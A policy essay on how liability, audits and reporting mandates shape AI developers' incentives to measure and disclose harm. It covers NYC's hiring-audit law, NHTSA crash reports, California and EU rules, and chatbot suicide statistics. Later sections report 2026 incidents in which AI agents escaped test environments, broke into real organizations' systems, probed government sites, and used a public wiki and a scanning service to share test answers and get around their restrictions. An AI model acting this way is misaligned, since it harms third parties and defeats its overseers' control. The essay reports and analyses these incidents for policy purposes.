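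The proposal gives the developer no discount, so a bad audit result would be just as expensive. An injured user could still sue. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish only a summary of an audit, but keeping the full report confidential doesn't make it privileged. A company worried about discovery would have the same reason as before to avoid a thorough audit. Trivial findings would be less of a problem, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an audit if they find something important.

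They are wary of going further and shielding developers who submit to audits from liability. A broad shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off, they write. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a system in a way the developer couldn't have prevented even by following best practices. A shield limited to such cases would exclude most of the harms in the chatbot lawsuits, where the families blame the product's own replies.

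The safe harbor could still improve developers' incentives by making outside evidence more common. If researchers can test a chatbot without losing their accounts, they are more likely to discover a danger that its developer never looked for, so the developer gains less by not looking. But researchers would mostly be testing with invented users. They would need the developer's logs to learn how many real teenagers had received the same dangerous advice, and a safe harbor for researchers doesn't require the developer to keep those logs or share them.

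## What happens when the law orders AI developers to test, log or report?

Discounts and safe harbors reward companies that look for harm but don't require them to look. A legislature can instead order companies to test their products, keep logs or report injuries, and fine those that don't. In the United States, such orders have covered automated cars since 2021 and New York City employers that use hiring software since 2023.

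### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

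The audit compares how often the tool advances candidates from each group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, which gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

Few employers posted audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

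This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output in one of three ways:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- It uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two employers can therefore use identical software, and one can avoid being covered by the law by deciding that its recruiters give more weight to the interview. Outsiders can't check this. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, much as Google kept a face-matching feature out of Illinois.

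Several auditing firms told researchers about clients that had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have considered withholding the results safer, because a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low ratio in a discrimination case.

A fine for withholding the results of a required test works only if the expected fine is larger than the expected liability from releasing them. Suppose an employer that doesn't post a required audit has a 1% chance of paying the maximum daily fine for a whole year, which is $547,500. Its expected fine is about $5,500. If posting a bad audit would raise its chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case by one percentage point, posting would cost it $50,000 on average.

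The early evidence seemed to fit this account, because only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later covered 116 audits, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one audit contains many ratios, but the second shows that quite a few employers did post unfavorable results.

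Many of the posted audits were also poor evidence about the tools they covered. The law allows an auditor to use invented test data when there isn't enough real data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, and in another the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. An employer can also rely on data pooled from several companies, which may include none of its own applicants.

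Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question, which is an extreme assumption. The share would be 28% if the unidentified applicants resembled the others.

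New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

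The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement department has since gained money, staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. No fine under the hiring law appears to be public so far. New York's experience is therefore better evidence about orders that a city barely enforces than about orders in general.

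### Crash reports from automated cars

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required makers and operators of automated cars to report crashes. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a serious crash within five days if the car's driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, an air bag opens, or a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The previous version allowed one day for the worst crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

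The five days start when the company has "notice", which the order defines very broadly. A signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it, so a company can't delay its report by investigating slowly. But if the car sends no signal and nobody reports the crash, the five days never start.

The number of reports therefore depends on how well a company's cars transmit data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one without it. Driverless cars usually record a lot of data, but many privately owned cars with driver assistance send little or none, so the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

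In the first figures NHTSA published, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many cars on the road, and they send it crash data automatically, so the total doesn't show that its system was more dangerous than a rival's. Companies don't have to report how many cars they have or how far the cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

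A carmaker could lower its count by building cars that transmit less, and the order wouldn't penalize it for that. No published evidence shows that a carmaker has done so. Driverless-car companies would find it hard because they need the recordings to improve their software.

Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The best-known case concerns Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that belonged to General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

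Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although employees had already seen it on video. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted in a criminal case to filing a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. These sums were small next to its other losses. California suspended its permits for driverless cars within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

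Cruise got into trouble over what it left out of a report, and the car's video made the omission easy to prove. Other companies could conclude that they should report fully or that they should record less. A driverless car can't work without cameras, so its maker has little choice but to record. A chatbot developer has no operating permit to lose and could decide not to keep transcripts.

### What the newer AI laws require

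Several newer laws order AI companies to detect, log or report harm. The table lists when each duty begins and what a company can leave unmeasured and still comply.

| Law | Duty | What starts the duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 (October 2026) | Make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal talk | Operating a chatbot that the law covers | How often the chatbot makes a crisis worse |
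| California SB 243 (reports from July 2027) | Report the number of crisis referrals each year | Issuing a referral | Users who needed a referral and got none |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovering the incident | Most harm to individual users |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models (August 2025) | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay | Learning of the incident | How common less serious harm is |
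| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (December 2027 or August 2028) | Record events automatically and keep the logs | Selling or using the system | Most consumer chatbots |

Connecticut's law comes closest to requiring operators to look for signs of harm. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* explains that operators must make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and have a protocol for responding. An operator that switched off the classifier that detects these signs, to avoid knowing which users were suicidal, would therefore break the law even if nobody could show that a user had been harmed.

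An operator that hasn't tested its classifier would also have trouble showing that its efforts were reasonable. Suppose an operator runs its classifier on 1,000 messages, 200 of which psychologists have marked as suicidal, and the classifier finds 150 of them. The company now has a record that it misses a quarter of suicidal messages. A plaintiff could use that figure, but a company with no figure might be worse off, because the legal question is whether it made a reasonable effort. In terms of the earlier model, the duty raises the chance that a company pays when it didn't test.

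California's annual count has the same weakness as NHTSA's. Better detection raises the total, and SB 243 doesn't require an operator to say how many users it has, so a reader comparing two operators' totals could easily think one is more dangerous when it is just better at detection.

### How the definition of an incident limits a report

SB 53's reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident". The term covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore probably doesn't have to report the suicide of one teenager after months of conversation with its chatbot.

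A model that deceives its developer can also count under SB 53's definition, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) studied incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules set by their developers or others. They write that nearly all of these incidents appear to fall outside the definition, but they leave whether any particular incident qualifies to a separate legal analysis.

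A narrow definition spares a state office thousands of minor reports. It also makes looking for minor problems less risky, since finding one creates no duty to report it. But the state then learns about most incidents only if the developer or someone outside the company publishes them. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that developers control the records, decide what to call each event and choose when to disclose it.

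They want a reporting system to count the cases that safeguards contained as well as the failures. If a regulator knew that agents had tried to leave their test environment 1,000 times and succeeded twice, it could tell whether the safeguards were improving. A report of the two escapes alone wouldn't show this. As an example of a better record, they cite a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which reported how many test runs it had carried out.

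The definition in Europe's AI Act is broader in that a serious incident includes one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. Under a voluntary code of practice for the largest models, a company has ten days to report a death after learning that its model was involved. The same teenager's suicide could therefore require a report in Europe and none under SB 53. The company would still need to suspect a connection, which is less likely if nobody reads the conversations.

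EU law requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Suppliers must also collect and analyze data on how the systems perform after sale. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

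The requirement to analyze performance is at least as important as the requirement to log, because hiring software could store every applicant's score for six months without anyone comparing men's scores with women's.

### Would companies hide what they know without such orders?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments shouldn't wait for more evidence of AI's dangers before requiring companies to produce it. They distinguish rules about what a company may build, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how the company works, such as a requirement to print nutrition labels. They write that uncertainty about a danger can be a reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to require the label now.

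Most of the paper's 15 proposals would make developers write documents such as risk assessments, monitoring reports after release or accounts of serious incidents. Authorities would see the full documents and the public would see redacted ones. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The paper predicts that developers would compete to improve their safety practices, because a careless company's documents would make it look bad.

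They argue that without such rules, developers have "a perverse incentive to intentionally suppress documentation of dangers". Their evidence is fairly thin. They quote an article by legal writers that warns companies about engineers who describe a design flaw in an email, and they cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car rear-ended it.

The Pinto case only partly supports the argument that lawsuits discourage companies from writing about known dangers. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. The company could have made it safer for a few dollars or less per car, but sold the car without the changes. The test results hurt Ford badly in court because it had ignored them, so the case gives a company as much reason to fix a known danger as to stop writing about it.

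Better support comes from the lawyers who told Schwarcz and colleagues that they discouraged written reports on data breaches. But those lawyers weren't advising AI developers about safety tests, and the largest AI developers publish many test results voluntarily. Casper and colleagues describe a real incentive, but they go too far when they predict that companies will generally suppress such records unless the law requires them.

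Although they don't spell it out, their remedy would also give companies more reason to protect their users. In the earlier example, a company without records had a 5% chance of paying $1,000 for each harmed user, so preventing one injury saved it $50 on average. With records, the chance was 30% and the saving was $300. If every company has to keep the records, none can gain by staying ignorant. But the company saved $130,000 by staying ignorant, so the expected penalty for disobeying the order would have to be larger than that. New York City's penalty probably wasn't that large for many employers.

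Casper and colleagues consider the objection that these documents could lead to more liability and stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded judges or lawmakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't be protected from such information. That is a good answer for the public, but it also confirms to a company's lawyers that an honest document is dangerous, so they have reason to put as little information as possible in the required one.

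### Three ways to comply without learning much

A company can meet the requirement on paper without testing anything meaningful, as the New York employer whose auditor tested the tool on random numbers did. Comparing companies' documents in court would help less if every competitor's documents were equally uninformative, although a judge can still find a whole industry careless.

Audit results can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. New York's law requires auditors to be independent but lets employers choose and pay them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a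 reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A law on AI audits could copy this design, though chatbots are harder to check than smokestacks.

A company can also describe its product in a way that keeps it outside the law, as 23 of the 26 employers may have done. For example, a developer might call its chatbot a homework assistant to avoid rules on companion chatbots, even if many users treat it as a friend. Lawmakers can make this harder by defining covered products by how people use them, rather than how companies describe them. Regulators then need usage data, which may exist only in the developer's logs.

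Finally, a company can work on the harms that an auditor will see and neglect the rest. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a developer that divides its safety effort among several harms and an auditor that can't examine them all equally well. The auditor sees only statistics with random noise added to protect individuals' privacy, and can reduce the noise in some only by accepting more in others.

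In the paper's worked example, a product causes three harms, each of size 1. If the auditor watches all three equally, the developer reduces each to about 0.84. If the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer roughly doubles its effort there and cuts its effort on the other two by more than 70%. The first harm falls to 0.69 while the others rise to 0.95 each, so total harm increases slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. But if the first harm matters three times as much as each of the others, society is better off when the auditor concentrates on it.

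Concentrating an audit on one harm can be the right choice if the auditor picks the worst one. Burnat and Davidson also show that strategic behavior by the developer doesn't always make the auditor's problem worse. They tested the model on synthetic data, so their results don't measure how much real developers shift their effort.

The danger is plausible for chatbots because the state laws concentrate on suicide and self-harm. A company with ten safety researchers might assign eight to the suicide classifier and none to delusions or eating disorders. Suicide is a sensible priority, but a legislature that names a few harms will probably learn less about those it didn't think of. It could reduce this risk by letting the auditor choose some subjects each year without announcing them in advance.

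### Government evaluators inside the company

Congress could go further and take away AI companies' power to decide whether their systems are tested. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

If evaluators could choose their own tests and read internal data, a company would gain much less by refusing to study a danger, because the evaluators might study it anyway. The company also couldn't limit its auditor to invented data, or hide a bad result from the government by not publishing it. Large American banks already work under a similar arrangement, with government examiners assigned to them full time.

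Evaluators would still depend on what the company stores. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, they can't find out what happened to a user over six months. They might also spend most of their time on weapons and cyberattacks, which would leave the company nearly as free as before not to measure harm to ordinary users.

Much would depend on who else could see what the evaluators learned. Federal law lets a bank give privileged documents to its regulators without losing the privilege against private plaintiffs. A similar rule for AI companies would make their staff more willing to speak openly, but an injured user could sue without learning that the government had already found the danger.

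## What do AI developers look for now, and what have they disclosed?

Government evaluators don't yet work inside American AI companies, so the public learns about harm mostly from what the companies choose to publish. The largest developers keep many records and measure a fair amount but publish only some of the results.

### What developers watch for and how long they keep it

OpenAI's systems look for signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations. In September 2025 the company began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a model that it said follows safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers may read the conversation and can ban the user or alert the police. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude that looks for talk of suicide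 and self-harm, and users see a banner about crisis services when it finds any.

Developers keep conversations for different lengths of time. ChatGPT keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then normally erases it within 30 days. In 2025, Google kept conversations with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, or up to three years if human reviewers had read them. If a classifier flagged a conversation for breaking Anthropic's rules, the company's policy that year let it keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. After two years, a lawyer might therefore get a score suggesting that a user had planned violence, but not the messages it was based on.

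Many users never delete their conversations, so these companies often have enough data to see how a user changed over several months. Short retention periods are therefore not the main reason they publish so little about slow harms such as growing isolation.

### How many ChatGPT users talk about suicide?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of each of three problems in a given week. A company afraid of lawsuits might keep such figures private. The table converts the shares into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users cited by the Australian Psychological Society.

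| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Users per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row. To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each problem, had clinicians review them, and looked for matching conversations in real use.

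Rare problems are hard to count this way. If 500 of every million messages are about suicide, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 450 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A simple count of flags would then be nearly three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that its estimates may change materially. It didn't publish its system's error rates, so readers can't correct for them.

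OpenAI also didn't disclose how often ChatGPT gave those users a bad answer. It said that after an update, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its guidelines 65% less often in real use, but it didn't give the earlier rate. If, for example, 2% of the 1.2 million users had been getting a bad reply each week, a 65% reduction would leave 8,400 still getting one. If the earlier rate had been 10%, it would leave 42,000.

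To calculate the reduction, OpenAI presumably had to estimate the failure rate before and after the update, so it seems to have measured the failures but published only the improvement. The missing rates would be more useful to a plaintiff than the number of suicidal users, because having users in crisis doesn't by itself put a company at fault. OpenAI may also have had a scientific reason to leave the rates out. Clinicians who judged the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and a comparison between two versions can be more reliable than either version's rate.

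OpenAI published scores from test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model followed OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to fail, so readers can't use the remaining 9% to estimate how many real users got a bad answer.

Anthropic came closer to measuring harm by the chatbot itself. In January 2026 it published a study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. Roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. The researchers could measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript doesn't show what the user did next. The result also can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people.

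OpenAI's estimates don't separate teenagers from adults, though most of the new chatbot laws are meant to protect teenagers. Other developers have generally published less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave companies an average of 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before, partly because the criteria were tougher. The researchers found that companies were especially secretive about how people used their models and what effects the models had.

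### Break-ins during tests

Developers also check what their models do during tests. To find out whether a model can hack, they have it attack invented companies on a practice network. In 2026 several models reached the internet from such tests and broke into real organizations' systems.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so the next day. An OpenAI team had noticed problematic behavior by models in late May, but its warning didn't lead to an adequate response. OpenAI later acknowledged that it hadn't given its internal tests the protections it used for customers.

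Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three victims before publishing the report, and neither had noticed anything.

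Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had erased them after 30 days, those from April would have been gone by July. It had less reason to erase them than to erase users' conversations, because test transcripts usually contain little private information and are valuable to engineers.

Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization, the company found some that it hadn't searched, including one that contained the break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

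Meta confirmed a similar break-in on August 5, after The Information had reported it, according to Shepparton News. CTV News reports that Meta blamed an error by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several developers. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Google did not confirm three break-ins from May until September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google may therefore have known for about seven weeks before it told the public, although it said it had contacted the affected organizations.

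The table shows what led to each disclosure. It includes a case, described below, in which OpenAI's agents used a German website as a message board.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | July 16–21 | The victim announced a break-in |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | July 30 | Anthropic's search, after OpenAI's announcement |
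| Meta | Before August | August 5 | A press report |
| OpenAI and the German website | May–June | September 4 | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | September 9 | Collecting records for METR |
| Google | May | September 18 | A press report |

Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI announced two more escapes from tests in early August. At about the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 test runs.

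### What outsiders found

In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on September 4, researchers reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, had used the site to share answers to a test and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe OpenAI had already discovered this activity. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026).

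Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI models, found older traces of agent activity in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that checks websites for security threats. Anyone can request a scan, and agents had used the service to get around limits on their own internet access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. It presents fairly strong evidence of agent activity from March 6, at least two months before the previously reported cases at Hugging Face and on the German wiki, and weaker evidence from November 2025. Anthropic's January break-in also came before March, so the scans are the earliest known activity only if the November evidence holds up.

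The agents in Transluce's data tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes these attacks as undisclosed. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported two more failed attempts and aggressive probing of other government sites. They found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

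The problem extends beyond the American companies that made announcements. In October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed attempts by models from MiniMax, Z.ai and xAI to get around websites' restrictions while taking public benchmarks, though nobody established that any had succeeded. Anyone can run these benchmarks, so the developers may not have known about the attempts.

Like the pharmacy records in the Vioxx case, urlquery's logs were outside the developers' control. But they cover only agents that happened to use this service and often don't identify the developer, so researchers can't use them to calculate what share of incidents companies disclose.

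An earlier study, *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), examined how companies respond to harm that is already public. It analyzed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 of the incidents, as responses from the companies responsible. The study found that only five of these reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. The other 97% were something else, such as a parent's letter to other parents or a comment that a journalist had requested. Companies had therefore volunteered official statements in at most 0.5% of the 962 incidents.

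That figure probably understates how often companies respond, because a statement counts only if someone submits it to the database and an editor tags it. The figure also excludes incidents that only the company knows about. But the five official statements included almost nothing about what the companies had learned or would change. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organizations got more substantial responses than individual users. For example, when a Microsoft product harmed an organization, the company opened an investigation within a month.

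The victims of the 2026 break-ins were also organizations, so the developers may not be as open about harm to users. Harm to a user often leaves no outside record, unlike an agent's attack on a website, which leaves traces in the website's logs.

### Why did the companies speak up?

The risk of liability gave Anthropic a good reason to stay silent. Its known victims hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they were unlikely to sue unless the company told them, which it did three days after finding the incidents. A lawyer might have supported early notice because it could limit the damage and make the company look responsible, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic published a more damaging account in September. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned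 in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Anthropic's safety commitments better explain the September report. The company also agreed to let METR examine a wide range of transcripts and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Reputation probably mattered too. The July report praised OpenAI for its openness, then listed ways Anthropic's own incidents differed, most of them favorable to Anthropic.

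Fear of a leak may have affected all of Irregular's clients, because several developers had used the company for testing and none could be sure the incidents would stay secret. After Anthropic named Irregular in its report, journalists had a reason to ask about the company's other clients. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after press reports, so publicity explains the timing of their statements better than a policy of openness does. They may also have been waiting to finish their investigations.

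OpenAI's two cases allow a rough comparison. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after making the connection, when Hugging Face was already investigating in public. Volunteers ran the German wiki and were far less able to trace the agents, and OpenAI had not disclosed that case when outsiders did. The likelihood of discovery may explain the difference, but so may severity, because a break-in at a major AI platform is more serious than posts on a small website.

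New reporting rules probably explain little of this disclosure, because California's definition of a reportable incident appears to exclude nearly all of these cases. The companies may still have hoped that openness would discourage stricter laws. The incidents are also poor evidence about the effects of per-person penalties, since each harmed a few organizations at most.

Outside investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company studying the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR (2026) adds that the company supplied a fuller set of transcripts in August, after the investigators pointed out gaps. The investigation covered events from June 26, about a month after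 OpenAI's own team first noticed problems.

### Did a lawsuit or a penalty change what developers do?

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. A week later the company announced stronger protections for teenagers and the new handling of conversations about acute distress. When it released its estimates in October, about two months after the lawsuit, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

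The timing is weak evidence that the lawsuit led OpenAI to publish its estimates. In September, the FTC had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measured chatbots' effects on children. California enacted SB 243 in October, two weeks before the estimates came out, and newspapers had been covering the Raine case throughout. OpenAI had also published research with MIT on emotional reliance in March, five months before the family sued, so the lawsuit may have sped up work that was already under way.

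After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting dangerous users to the police. It told the Canadian government about the change that month, after ministers summoned its executives and before the first family sued. The company may have expected lawsuits, but pressure from the government and the public was more immediate.

Anthropic made some of the best-documented changes to monitoring without any known fine or lawsuit over the incidents. It published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) a month after reporting the first three break-ins. The company now monitors its tests more thoroughly, sets security requirements for outside testing companies, and plans to publish regular reports on its models' behavior with clear criteria for what to include.

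The clearest example of a developer responding to a regulator comes from Italy. In March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after agreeing to ask users there to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. Losing a whole national market until it complied gave the company a much stronger incentive than most daily fines would. But a child could still lie, so OpenAI learned little about how many of its Italian users were children.
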